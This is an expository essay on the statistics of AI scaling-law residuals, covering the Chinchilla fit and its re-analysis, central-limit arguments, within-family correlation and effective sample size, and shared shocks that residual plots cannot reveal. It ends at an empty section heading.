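# Can the Residuals of AI Scaling-Law Fits Be Treated as Independent Noise?

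## What a scaling-law residual is, and what calling it noise assumes

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of trained AI models. It relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it. Developers use these curves to plan expensive training runs from cheap ones, and forecasters use them to predict how capable the next models will be. No model lands exactly on the curve, and the gap between its actual performance and the curve is the residual. People usually call residuals noise, which involves several assumptions that can fail separately.

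The best-known scaling law for language models comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and described the results with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). $N$ is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for having a finite model, where $A$ sets the size of the penalty and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for finite data.

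Chinchilla, the model the team built to test the law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The team's unrounded estimates give it a loss of 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14, or about 1.92. Most of that is the floor $E$. A gap of 0.01 between a result and the curve is therefore about half a percent of the loss, but over 4 percent of the part that more parameters and data could remove.

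To find the five constants, the analyst picks a penalty for gaps and searches for the constants that make the total penalty smallest. Least squares, the method in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, charges each run the square of the gap between observed and fitted loss. A gap ten times as large then costs a hundred times as much, so one bad run can drag the whole curve. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss on log residuals instead. They took $z = \log L_i - \log \hat{L}_i$, where $L_i$ is the observed loss of run $i$ and $\hat{L}_i$ the fitted one, and charged

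$$\text{Huber}_{\delta}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \ \text{ if } |z| \le \delta, \qquad \delta\left(|z| - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

with $\delta = 0.001$. A small gap in logs is practically a percentage, so this penalty is quadratic up to a gap of 0.1 percent and rises in a straight line after that. A 2 percent gap costs about a tenth of what half its square would cost. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this the most common choice in the field.

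Whether a fit uses the loss or its logarithm affects the assumptions about noise as well as the curve. Fitting the log of the loss treats errors as percentages of the loss. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, advises against taking logs merely to turn a power law into a straight line, because this also changes the distribution of the errors and exaggerates those at small values.

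### Error term, residual and forecast miss

People use "noise" to mean three different gaps. The error term is the gap between a result and the true curve, which is the average result the same experiment would give over endless repetitions. *Process Modeling*, a chapter in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats every observation as the value of a function plus a random error of this kind. We can't observe the error term because we don't know the true curve. The residual is the gap between a result used in the fit and the fitted curve. The forecast miss is the gap between a new result, not used in the fit, and the curve's prediction for it.

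Write $f$ for the true curve, $\hat{f}$ for the fitted one and $\varepsilon$ for the error term. Then

$$\text{residual}_i = \varepsilon_i - [\hat{f}(x_i) - f(x_i)], \qquad \text{miss} = \varepsilon_{new} - [\hat{f}(x_{new}) - f(x_{new})]$$

The two expressions look alike, but the analyst chose $\hat{f}$ to make the residuals small and had no such influence over the miss.

A run's residual can change when the curve is refitted, even though the run stays the same. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs from a published figure and refitted the same formula. Their constants give a loss of about 1.97 for a model with Chinchilla's size and data, while the original constants give 1.92. A run there with a loss of 1.95 would lie below the new curve and above the original one. The original team's optimizer, the program that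 searches for the constants, had stopped too early. The original paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough on its own to shift the centre of the residuals away from zero.

Residuals are also a poor guide to the size of forecast errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) compares the formula's average Huber loss on the runs in the fit with its loss on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times the compute. The average is $0.8 \times 10^{-5}$ on the fitted runs and $9.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to $9.8 \times 10^{-5}$ on the held-out runs. Under the Huber formula, these correspond to typical errors of a little under 1 percent and 9 to 10 percent. A forecaster who used the spread of the residuals to predict the held-out errors would have underestimated them about tenfold.

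The data may not be enough to determine the curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a synthetic example in which two sets of constants come within 1 percent of the best possible fit. At 300 times the training range, the two curves differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Residuals are small partly because the formula's constants are chosen to make them small. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies the formula to a model of biological cells and reports residuals of about 2 percent or less on 22 runs. Fitting five constants to 22 points leaves 17 degrees of freedom, so under ordinary least squares with independent, equally variable errors, the average squared residual would be about 17/22 of the true error variance. The team also held four further runs out of the fit, which give a fairer test.

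Fitting also correlates the residuals with one another, even when the errors are independent. The simplest curve is a constant, fitted as the mean of $n$ results. Its residuals must sum to zero, so if one is high, the others are on average low. With independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, each residual has variance $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$ and each pair has covariance $-\sigma^2/n$, which gives a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$. This correlation is −0.25 for five points and about −0.004 for 240, so it hardly matters in a large data set.

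The opposite case, in which the errors are dependent but the residuals look independent, is more worrying. Suppose a shared shock, one cause that moves several results together, raises all $n$ results by the same amount $u$. The mean rises by $u$ too, so $u$ cancels out of every residual. The residuals then look just as they would with independent errors, including the correlation of $-1/(n-1)$, but the fitted mean is wrong by $u$. A clean residual plot therefore cannot rule out a shock shared by every point.

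### The four assumptions

Calling the residuals noise usually means assuming that the errors have mean zero at every scale, equal variance, independence and a normal (bell-curve) shape. NIST's *What are the typical underlying assumptions in process modeling?* lists six assumptions, which include all of these except independence. The closest assumption on the list is random sampling, although the handbook includes a check for independence elsewhere.

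If the residuals have mean zero at every scale, the fitted curve is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment the fits would centre on the true curve. (This is exact for a mean or a straight line, and approximate for a power law with enough data.) It is not enough for the residuals to average zero overall, since a curve can still run too high for small models and too low for large ones. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, where losses were up to 70 percent above those of models with similar compute. The formula errs in one direction for such runs, so adding more of them would not average the error away. Zhao advises treating systematic residuals as a sign that the law may lack something, such as a change of regime or an effect of the data mixture.

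*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) pools 650 residuals from a law for models that process images and text. The average residual rises from −0.037 among results with the lowest observed error to +0.014 among those with the highest. Some of that rise would appear even if the law were perfectly correct, because results whose error is low by chance tend to fall in the lowest group. Sorting by model size or fitted value avoids this problem.

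Equal variance means errors are as widely spread for small models as for large ones. Together with independence, it makes the textbook standard errors valid, but it often fails in scaling data. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger residuals in runs using up to $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations than in bigger runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025), which proposes a refined law called Farseer, reports residuals close to random noise, with an amplitude that falls from 0.002 to 0.0004 as models grow.

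Unequal variance alone doesn't bias the curve, but it distorts the error band used to judge a new result. Most methods use one estimate of variability for every prediction, as NIST's *The random errors have a constant standard deviation* points out. If small models dominate that estimate, the band is too wide for large models, and a large model's real departure from the curve can be mistaken for noise.

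Errors are independent when knowing one tells you nothing about another. Standard errors then shrink with the square root of the number of runs. Besiroglu and colleagues used this rule to show that something was wrong with the original fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. The refit gave an 80 percent interval about fifty times as wide, so matching the original would have taken about 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. The original interval was too narrow because the optimizer stopped early, but dependence can also make the interval too narrow in a correctly computed fit, because the calculation treats every run as new information.

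Suppose we average the results of 20 models, and 30 percent of the variance of each error, $\sigma^2$, comes from a shock common to all of them. Averaging cuts the individual part of the variance from $0.70\sigma^2$ to $0.035\sigma^2$ but leaves the shared $0.30\sigma^2$ unchanged, so the true standard error of the mean is about $0.58\sigma$. The textbook formula gives about $0.19\sigma$, because the shock moves every result and their mean by the same amount and so doesn't appear in the residuals. The mean is still unbiased over repetitions with fresh shocks, but its error bar is too narrow by a factor of about three. A shock that affects only the largest models also tilts the fitted curve, and extrapolation magnifies the tilt.

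The assumption that residuals are normally distributed matters least for estimating the curve and most for predicting a single new result. Averaging over many points reduces the effect of the distribution's shape, but one new model can come from a heavy tail. The rule that 95 percent of results fall within about two standard deviations therefore depends on normality. Analysts who use the Huber loss have in effect already given up that assumption. Besiroglu and colleagues show that minimising this loss is equivalent to assuming errors with a bell-shaped centre and exponential tails, which are heavier than normal ones. Forecasters often defend normality and independence together by saying that many small unrelated causes add up, but this assumes that the causes are unrelated, which is the point in dispute.

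A textbook prediction interval depends on all four assumptions. It must also include the uncertainty in the fitted curve, and the new result must come from the same process as the old ones.

### Three kinds of data

Whether the assumptions hold depends heavily on where the data points came from. They are most likely to hold in a controlled sweep, a set of training runs in which one team varies model size or the amount of data and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, drew the text for all their scaling runs from one collection. The fitted constants absorb the effects of whatever the runs share, such as that text or the network design. The remaining errors come from sources such as random starting values, data order and imperfect tuning, and it is at least plausible that many of these are independent from run to run.

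Some runs in a sweep can also be repeated at identical settings, as NIST recommends, to estimate the noise without relying on the fitted curve. But developers can typically afford to train the largest models only once.

The data points in a sweep can still have hidden dependence. Most of the papers in Li and colleagues' survey that report a number of data points used fewer than 50, and some studies get more by taking several checkpoints (saved snapshots) from the same run. In their first method, which did not use the formula above, Hoffmann and colleagues picked the best model at each of 1,500 levels of compute from far fewer runs. Neighbouring levels must often have shared a run, so the 1,500 results were not independent.

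How the curve is used also matters. If the next run follows the same recipe as the runs used to fit the curve, the recipe's quirks affect both the curve and the new result, so they largely cancel out of the forecast error, but they do not cancel when someone uses the curve to judge another developer's model. Zhao therefore treats scaling laws as regularities of a controlled family of experiments, useful while the architecture, data mixture, optimizer and evaluation stay comparable.

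Collections of published models lack that control. Many developers trained the models in different ways, and the analyst fits one curve through all their scores. Models from one developer or lineage often share data, architecture or even a base model, so a good data set can raise a whole family's scores above the curve. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimates how much the slope of such a relation varies across benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), contributors, architectures and other groupings. The standard deviation of the slope was 94 percent of the average slope. With that much variation, a single curve leaves residuals that cluster by group, and ten models from one family may provide little more information than two or three. Scores on the same benchmark are also linked because the models all answered the same questions.

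A trend over time plots a measure of capability against release date. Two such measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, and the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, which is how long people take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. The release date stands in for compute, data and better methods, all of which change from year to year and seldom reverse. Developers build new models on the methods of previous ones, so an advance that lifts one model above the trend will probably lift its successors too. Six results in a row above the line would be strong evidence of a faster trend if the errors were independent, but if errors persist, all six could follow from one early advance.

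## The central-limit argument, and what correlated causes do to it

The usual defence of independent noise rests on the central limit theorem. When many independent causes add up and none is large compared with the total, their sum is nearly normally distributed, whatever the distribution of each cause. A training run seems to fit this description. The random starting values, the order of the training text, rounding in the hardware and dozens of imperfectly tuned settings each move its loss a little. The run's error should then be nearly normally distributed, and forecasters tend to conclude that it is also independent of the next run's error.

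More exactly, let $X_1, \dots, X_K$ be independent causes with mean zero and finite variances, and let $s_K^2$ be the sum of those variances. The distribution of $(X_1 + \dots + X_K)/s_K$ approaches the standard normal as $K$ grows if, for every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\frac{1}{s_K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[X_k^2 \cdot \mathbf{1}(|X_k| > \epsilon s_K)\right] \to 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of the total variance that comes from single causes taking values larger than $\epsilon$ times the spread of the sum. Probability theorists call this Lindeberg's condition. It lets the causes differ in size and shape but rules out a dominant one, because the largest cause's share of the variance must shrink towards zero.

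### From surveying errors to AI progress

According to Fischer's *A History of the Central Limit Theorem* (2011), Pierre-Simon Laplace found the essentials of the theorem in 1810. Fischer credits the later claim that real errors are sums of many small ones to Gotthilf Hagen, a Prussian engineer who wanted to explain to land surveyors how small errors accumulate. Some historians credit Laplace with this claim, but Fischer finds no explicit statement of it in Laplace's work. In 1837 Hagen assumed that the error of any measurement is the sum of infinitely many "elementary errors", all equally large and each as likely to be positive as negative. He derived the normal curve from this assumption.

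Hagen's teacher, the astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, doubted that anything so simple was true of real instruments. In 1838 he let the elementary errors have different sizes and distributions, and required only that there be many of them and that none be much larger than the others. He then listed 13 sources of error in one telescope and argued that they met his conditions.

Few later users of the hypothesis had such a list. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet and his followers applied Hagen's simple version to biological and social data. Fischer notes that nobody knew enough about the causes in those fields to check them one by one. Someone who appeals to many small causes to explain the residuals of published AI models is usually in Quetelet's position, because developers seldom publish enough about their training runs for an outsider to list the causes or compare their sizes.

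Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied a version of the argument to AI in a short exploratory post on why progress might be smooth from year to year. One explanation he considers is that engineers improve many mostly independent parts of a system at once, as they do with an aircraft, so good and bad luck average out. Another is that progress comes from many low-impact discoveries, so the yearly total varies little. A commenter found the second explanation the most convincing and added that high-impact discoveries tend to come early in a field, partly because there are more ways to stumble on them, which would make later progress smoother still.

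If discoveries arrive independently at an average rate of 100 a year and each adds the same amount, yearly progress varies by about 10 percent around its mean. At an average of four a year, it varies by about 50 percent.

Greenblatt doubts that current AI systems have many parts that merit separate work, since their architectures are fairly uniform and not very complex, although the hardware and software used for training offer more. He also thinks that machine learning has had relatively few meaningful advances. Each should have produced a spike, yet progress has looked fairly steady. He finds the impact of future discoveries hard to estimate, and he allows that steady progress in many fields may come from some unknown variable common to all of them. If progress is smooth because everyone depends on the same thing, such as a steadily growing supply of computing power, then the smoothness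 is a sign of dependence, since a change in that thing would move everyone's results at once.

### When the normal shape fails and when it survives

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) helps assess whether one cause dominates by breaking down the gains in training efficiency, meaning how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. The switch from LSTMs (an older network design) to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets. Rebalancing model size and the amount of training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, gives another factor of 3.7. Together, the innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale give a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the log total.

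The imbalance is even greater in terms of variance, which Lindeberg's condition concerns. If the three gains had been independent events with the same chance of happening, each one's share of the variance would be proportional to the square of its log gain, and the Transformer's share would be about 93 percent.

This is strong evidence that the past decade's progress did not come from many small causes, but it is much weaker evidence about the errors of today's models around a scaling law. Nearly all of these models are Transformers, so the gain from switching to Transformers is already part of their shared curve. The innovations that separate one Transformer from another may well be numerous and small. Still, the same measurements show how the next big innovation could behave. At the performance of a small Transformer trained with about $10^{15}$ operations, all the tested innovations together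 gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times, compared with roughly 3,360 times at the 2023 scale. An innovation whose gain grows with scale in this way moves the largest models furthest from the old curve.

A dominant cause can stay hidden if it is rare. Suppose 70 percent of the error variance $\sigma^2$ comes from a breakthrough that each model has a one-in-twenty chance of having, independently of the others, and the other 30 percent comes from many small causes. There is a 60 percent chance that none of the first ten models has the breakthrough. Their residuals would then look normal, with a standard deviation of about $0.55\sigma$. A model with the breakthrough would sit about $3.8\sigma$ away from them, or seven of those standard deviations. A forecaster who had fitted a normal distribution to the ten residuals would consider such a model practically impossible, even though one model in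 twenty has the breakthrough.

A dominant cause leaves the error normal only if that cause is itself normal. This follows from Harald Cramér's 1936 proof that if the sum of two independent quantities is exactly normal, both of them must be normal. Alan Turing had reached a similar view in an unpublished 1934 paper. According to Fischer, he wrote that the sum could approach the normal curve only "by a kind of accident" unless the individual terms were negligible.

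Mild dependence among the causes does less harm. Andrei Markov began extending the theorem to dependent causes in 1907, and Sergei Bernshtein later proved a version for weakly dependent causes, whose dependence fades as they get further apart. Suppose the causes form a sequence, such as successive steps in preparing the training text, and two causes $k$ steps apart have correlation $r^k$. The sum of a long sequence is still nearly normal, but its variance is about $(1+r)/(1-r)$ times the sum of the separate variances. With $r = 0.5$ the factor is 3, so a bell curve calculated by adding up the separate variances would be too narrow.

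The central-limit argument can fail when the dependence between causes doesn't fade. Take 100 causes of equal variance $v$ and suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because a rushed team tuned all its settings a little carelessly. The variance of the sum is $100v + 9{,}900 \times 0.1v = 1{,}090v$. A component shared by all the causes accounts for $1{,}000v$ of this, or 92 percent, so the sum's distribution takes its shape mostly from that shared component.

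### Two errors can share their causes

Even if all the conditions hold and each model's error is the sum of many small independent causes, it doesn't follow that the errors of different models are independent. The theorem concerns how causes add up within one error. Whether two errors are independent depends on whether they share causes.

Suppose the errors of models A and B are each the sum of 100 causes of equal variance, and 30 of those causes are shared. The two models might use the same text filter, tokenizer and test code, for instance. All 170 distinct causes are independent. Each error is close to normal, as in Hagen's argument, but the covariance of the two errors is the total variance of the 30 shared causes, so their correlation is $30/100 = 0.3$. Splitting the causes more finely doesn't change the correlation. With 10,000 causes in each error and 3,000 shared, the errors are closer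 to normal, but their correlation is still 0.3.

Normal-looking residuals are therefore no evidence of independence. A histogram or a normality test depends only on the shape of the distribution, not on which residual belongs to which model. The residuals of a hundred models from twenty families could have much the same bell shape as those of a hundred unrelated models but contain less than half the information about the average.

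### How much information dependent results contain

To put a number on the loss, statisticians split each error into a part that belongs to the whole family and a part that belongs to the model alone. In the notation of Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, the error of model $i$ in family $g$ is

$$u_{ig} = \alpha_g + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the shared shock, which takes one value for the whole family, and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ is the model's own part. All these parts are independent of one another. If the variances are $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the total is $\sigma^2 = \sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Two models in the same family have only $\alpha_g$ in common, so their errors have covariance $\sigma_\alpha^2$ and correlation

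$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

This is the within-family correlation, and it is also the family part's share of the error variance.

Averaging the errors of $n$ models from one family shrinks only the models' own parts, as in the previous section's example of 20 models, so the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{u}) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

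An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent errors would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 20 models and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective sample size is 6.9. With $\rho = 0.3$ it is 3.0.

| Models in the family | $\rho = 0.03$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
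| 20 | 12.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 33.3 | 10 | 3.3 |

The last row, $1/\rho$, is the upper limit on the effective sample size from one family, however many models it includes. At $\rho = 0.3$, going from 20 models to 100 adds about a quarter of one independent observation. Weak dependence imposes no such limit. If neighbouring results in a sequence have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation fades with distance, the effective sample size is about a third of the actual one, but it keeps growing as results are added.

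Adding a new model family increases the effective sample size much more than adding models to existing families. With several families of $m$ models each, the effective sample size is the total number of models divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Four families of five models, with $\rho = 0.3$, are equivalent to 9.1 independent models. Adding one model to each family raises this only to 9.6, while adding a fifth family of five raises it to 11.4.

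All this depends on the value of $\rho$, which has to be measured on real models. The statistical model also simplifies by giving every pair within a family the same correlation, although two versions of one base model probably have more in common than two models that a developer trained years apart.

### What happens to the slope

So far the calculation has been about an average, which corresponds to the level of a fitted curve. Forecasters often care more about the slope, meaning how fast performance improves with size or compute, and here the damage depends on how the families are spread along the horizontal axis. For families of $m$ models, the approximation that Cameron and Miller give for the factor by which dependence multiplies the slope's variance is

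$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_{\text{error}}$$

where $\rho_x$ is the within-family correlation of the predictor, such as the logarithm of compute, and $\rho_{\text{error}}$ is the $\rho$ of the previous formulas. If every family stays at a single scale, $\rho_x$ is 1. Four families of five models with $\rho_{\text{error}} = 0.3$ then have a factor of 2.2, so the true standard error of the slope is about 1.5 times the textbook one.

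Even a tiny correlation matters if the groups are large. Cameron and Miller cite a study by Brent Moulton of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states. The errors of people in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032, but the average state had 387 people in the sample. For a predictor that was the same for everyone in a state, the variance of the estimated coefficient was therefore 13.3 times the textbook value, and the standard error was 3.7 times the textbook value. A leaderboard with hundreds of fine-tuned versions of a few base models could have the same problem, even if the errors for versions of the same base model were only slightly correlated.

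The formula needs a correction when families differ in size. Cameron and Miller replace $m - 1$ with the average family size minus one, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. Suppose a collection has 20 models, of which 12 come from one developer and the other eight from eight different developers. The average family has 2.2 members, so $m - 1$ would be 1.2, but the corrected value is 6.6. With $\rho_x = 1$ and $\rho_{\text{error}} = 0.3$, the variance factor is then about 3.0 instead of 1.4, so one prolific developer can cause most of the increase in variance even in a collection that includes many developers.

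Comparing sizes within a family avoids most of this. The reason is visible in the least-squares formula for the slope, whose error is

$$\hat{b} - b = \frac{\sum_{i,g} (x_{ig} - \bar{x})\,u_{ig}}{\sum_{i,g} (x_{ig} - \bar{x})^2}$$

The shock $\alpha_g$ enters the numerator multiplied by the sum of $x_{ig} - \bar{x}$ over the family. If every model in the family is larger than average, all these terms are positive and add up without cancelling. If the family's sizes are centred on the overall average, the positive and negative terms cancel and the shock drops out. For example, training data that lift all of a developer's models equally raise that developer's line without making it steeper.

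When every family covers the same set of sizes, $\rho_x$ equals $-1/(m-1)$ and the factor becomes $1 - \rho_{\text{error}}$. The four families of five would then have a factor of 0.7 instead of 2.2. The slope is more precise than the textbook formula suggests, because that formula counts differences between families as noise. *Normal Regression Theory in the Presence of Intra-Class Correlation* (Halperin, 1951) includes a result for the same design. In a table with families as rows and sizes as columns, the usual test for differences between columns remains valid if the rows are independent and the entries within a row are equally correlated.

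Real collections are rarely laid out so neatly, but an analyst can get much the same protection by giving each family its own level and fitting a common slope. This removes only the errors that all models in a family share equally. Cameron and Miller give the example of schools, where a separate level for each school doesn't account for what pupils in the same classroom additionally share. Models in one developer's range that are built on the same base model are like those classmates. Separate levels also don't account for differences in slope between families, and *AI Cartography* found such differences between groups of models. When slopes differ, the precision of the average slope depends mainly on the number of families, regardless of how many model sizes each contains.

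### A shock common to every point

Comparisons between families at least reveal that families differ. If every point in the data has the same shock, there is nothing to compare. The previous section showed this for a simple mean, and the same is true of a fitted curve. Suppose the true relation between the logarithm of the loss and the logarithm of compute $C$ is a straight line, and a shock $u$ moves every point:

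$$\log L_i = a + b \log C_i + u + \varepsilon_i = (a + u) + b \log C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

A line with level $a + u$ and no shock would produce the same data. The fitted level therefore moves by $u$, and the slope and residuals stay the same.

The parameters in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can also absorb such a shock. If a fault in the test code lowers every measured loss by 0.02, the fitted floor $E$ falls by 0.02 and the other parameters stay the same. If the fault instead lowers every loss by 1 percent, $E$, $A$ and $B$ all fall by 1 percent and the exponents stay the same. This second result holds for both the Huber loss on log residuals and least squares on logs, since both depend only on the ratio of observed to fitted loss.

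If a flaw in the recipe hurts larger models more, so that the shock grows in proportion to $\log C$, the fitted slope absorbs the shock. Like a constant shift, it then doesn't show up in the residuals. The same is true of any disturbance that has the form of a term in the fitted curve.

A more elaborate statistic doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an analyst tries to measure the overall dependence by multiplying each residual by every residual, including itself, and adding up the products. The total equals the square of the sum of the residuals. Least squares with a fitted level forces that sum to be zero, so the total is zero whether the errors are independent or almost identical. Cameron and Miller show that the corresponding estimate of the slope's variance is also always zero. They suggest thinking of a single data set as one cluster, with the fitted level as that cluster's own effect.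 In scaling-law work, a sweep by one team samples only one family, so it can't be used to estimate how much families vary.

More runs of the same kind make the stated interval more misleading, because they narrow it around a level that is still wrong by $u$. To learn about the shock, researchers have to change whatever the runs have in common, for example by repeating a few of them with another text collection or different test code. Otherwise the shock stays hidden until the curve is used to predict a model that doesn't share it, such as one from a new developer, and the forecast misses.

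## Checking residuals from controlled training runs

Residuals are most likely to be independent in a controlled sweep, because the fitted constants absorb most of the shared recipe's effect on the runs. The residuals then reflect random variation specific to each run, plus any gap between the chosen formula and the true curve.

### Residuals that look like noise

The Farseer law in *Predictable Scale* is a good example. The team trained about 1,000 language models, spacing sizes and data amounts by factors of √2, and measured loss in bits per character on text kept out of training. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, usually called the Chinchilla formula, gives every model the same benefit from extra data. Farseer lets that benefit depend on size:

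$$L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)\,D^{-A(N)}$$

Here $U(N)$ is the loss that a model of size $N$ would have with unlimited data, and $A(N)$ and $B(N)$ describe how the rest of the loss falls with more data.

To check the data term, the team subtracted it from each run's loss, which should leave $U(N)$ plus an error. They averaged these remainders for each model size and plotted each run's difference from its size's average. The differences looked like Gaussian white noise, meaning normally distributed values with no pattern. This supports independence among runs of the same size, but the variance is not equal across sizes. The noise amplitude falls from 0.002 to 0.0004 as models grow. The variance therefore falls 25-fold, so one run at the largest size carries as much information as 25 at the smallest.

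This check cannot detect errors shared by all runs of one size, because subtracting each size's average removes them. If a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the training steps) had raised every loss at one size by 0.01, the plot would look the same. A shared error would show up in the next step, where the team fitted a smooth curve to the averages and got a relative error of 0.09 percent. The averages all exceed 0.21, so the absolute error is about 0.0002 or more, at least half the noise amplitude of the largest models. Some of that is noise from individual runs that averaging did not remove. If all of it were shared, and both the fit error and the noise amplitude were standard deviations, the errors of the largest models would have a within-size correlation of roughly 0.2.

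The Chinchilla formula can leave clean residuals too. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fits it separately to four versions of a language model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly, with 29 runs for each version. The largest residual is below 0.007, and the residuals show no trend with model size or amount of data. When a single law with six constants is fitted to all 116 runs, the largest residual rises to 0.036. Both cases use the same runs, with the same random variation, so the increase comes from the curve.

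### How a wrong formula links neighbouring residuals

The Farseer runs show the effect of the formula even more clearly. The team also fitted the Chinchilla formula to them, and its curve was too low at small amounts of data and too high at large ones. The residuals from the same runs had no pattern under the team's own formula.

To see why, let $f^*$ be the best curve that the formula allows and $m(x) = f(x) - f^*(x)$ its distance from the true curve. With enough data,

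$$\text{residual}_i \approx \varepsilon_i + m(x_i)$$

Even if the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent, two models of similar size have nearly the same misfit because $m$ is smooth, so their residuals tend to have the same sign. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the misfit has mean square $M^2$ over the sweep, the residuals of models close in size have a correlation of about $M^2/(M^2 + \sigma^2)$. This is the formula for the within-family correlation, with the misfit in place of the family's shared shock.

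A misfit no larger than the noise can still lead to a much larger forecast error. Suppose a team trains models of five sizes, each double the last, and numbers them $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$. The true curve contains a slight bend $cx^2$, but the team fits a straight line. The line can only match the bend's average, $2c$, so the misfits are $2c, -c, -2c, -c$ and $2c$. With $c = 0.001$, none exceeds 0.002, the noise amplitude of Farseer's small models. Two doublings past the largest model, the misfit is $14c$, or 0.014, in every run. Training more runs at the original five sizes would average out the noise but not remove the misfit.

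Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found a misfit of this kind. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models with 48 million to 983 million parameters. As the amount of data grew, the residuals rose for small models and fell for large ones. They then tried a formula that raises the sum of the size and data penalties to a fitted power $k$:

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

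The estimate of $k$ was about 0.41, whereas the Chinchilla formula fixes it at 1. On 1.7-billion-parameter models held out of the fit, the typical error fell from 0.0174 to 0.0056. At least two thirds of the original forecast error was therefore avoidable, and an analyst who treated that error as noise would have missed the better formula.

The rising residuals in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* are harder to interpret, because sorting by observed error would produce some rise even if the law were correct. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. In a least-squares fit, the slope of the residuals against the observed values equals $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the fit explains. Here $R^2$ is 0.898 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.041. If the errors are roughly normal and the five groups are equally large, a correct law would give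 average residuals of about −0.018 in the lowest group and +0.018 in the highest. The actual averages are −0.037 and +0.014. Sorting could account for about 0.037 of the 0.051 rise. Most of the remainder comes from the lowest group, where the law predicts too much error.

Those 650 results also come from only 26 published models, each tested on 25 combinations of benchmark and image size. If results from the same model had a correlation of 0.3, the 650 would provide about as much information as 79 independent results.

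### The Chinchilla re-analysis

The best-known case of residuals revealing a faulty fit is the 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues. The residuals were not centred on zero, mainly because rounding the exponent $\beta$ raised the predicted data penalty by about 13 percent, or 0.04 in loss, for a run with 100 billion tokens. Runs with similar amounts of data got similar shifts, so their residuals were biased in the same direction. This shared error came from the printed constants, not from the training runs.

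With unrounded constants, the original fit's residual plot looked nearly as good as the new fit's. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each set of constants, still rejected the original fit with a p-value of about $10^{-16}$. The test treats the 240 runs as independent, but it would easily reject the fit even if they carried only a third as much information as independent runs.

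*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later confirmed that the original confidence interval was far too narrow. It recovered the runs from the published figure more precisely and got an interval about 0.045 wide, close to the re-analysis result. The narrow interval reappears if every refit to resampled data starts from the same finished fit, a common shortcut that lets the optimizer stop before it has moved far.

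### Different curves through the same runs

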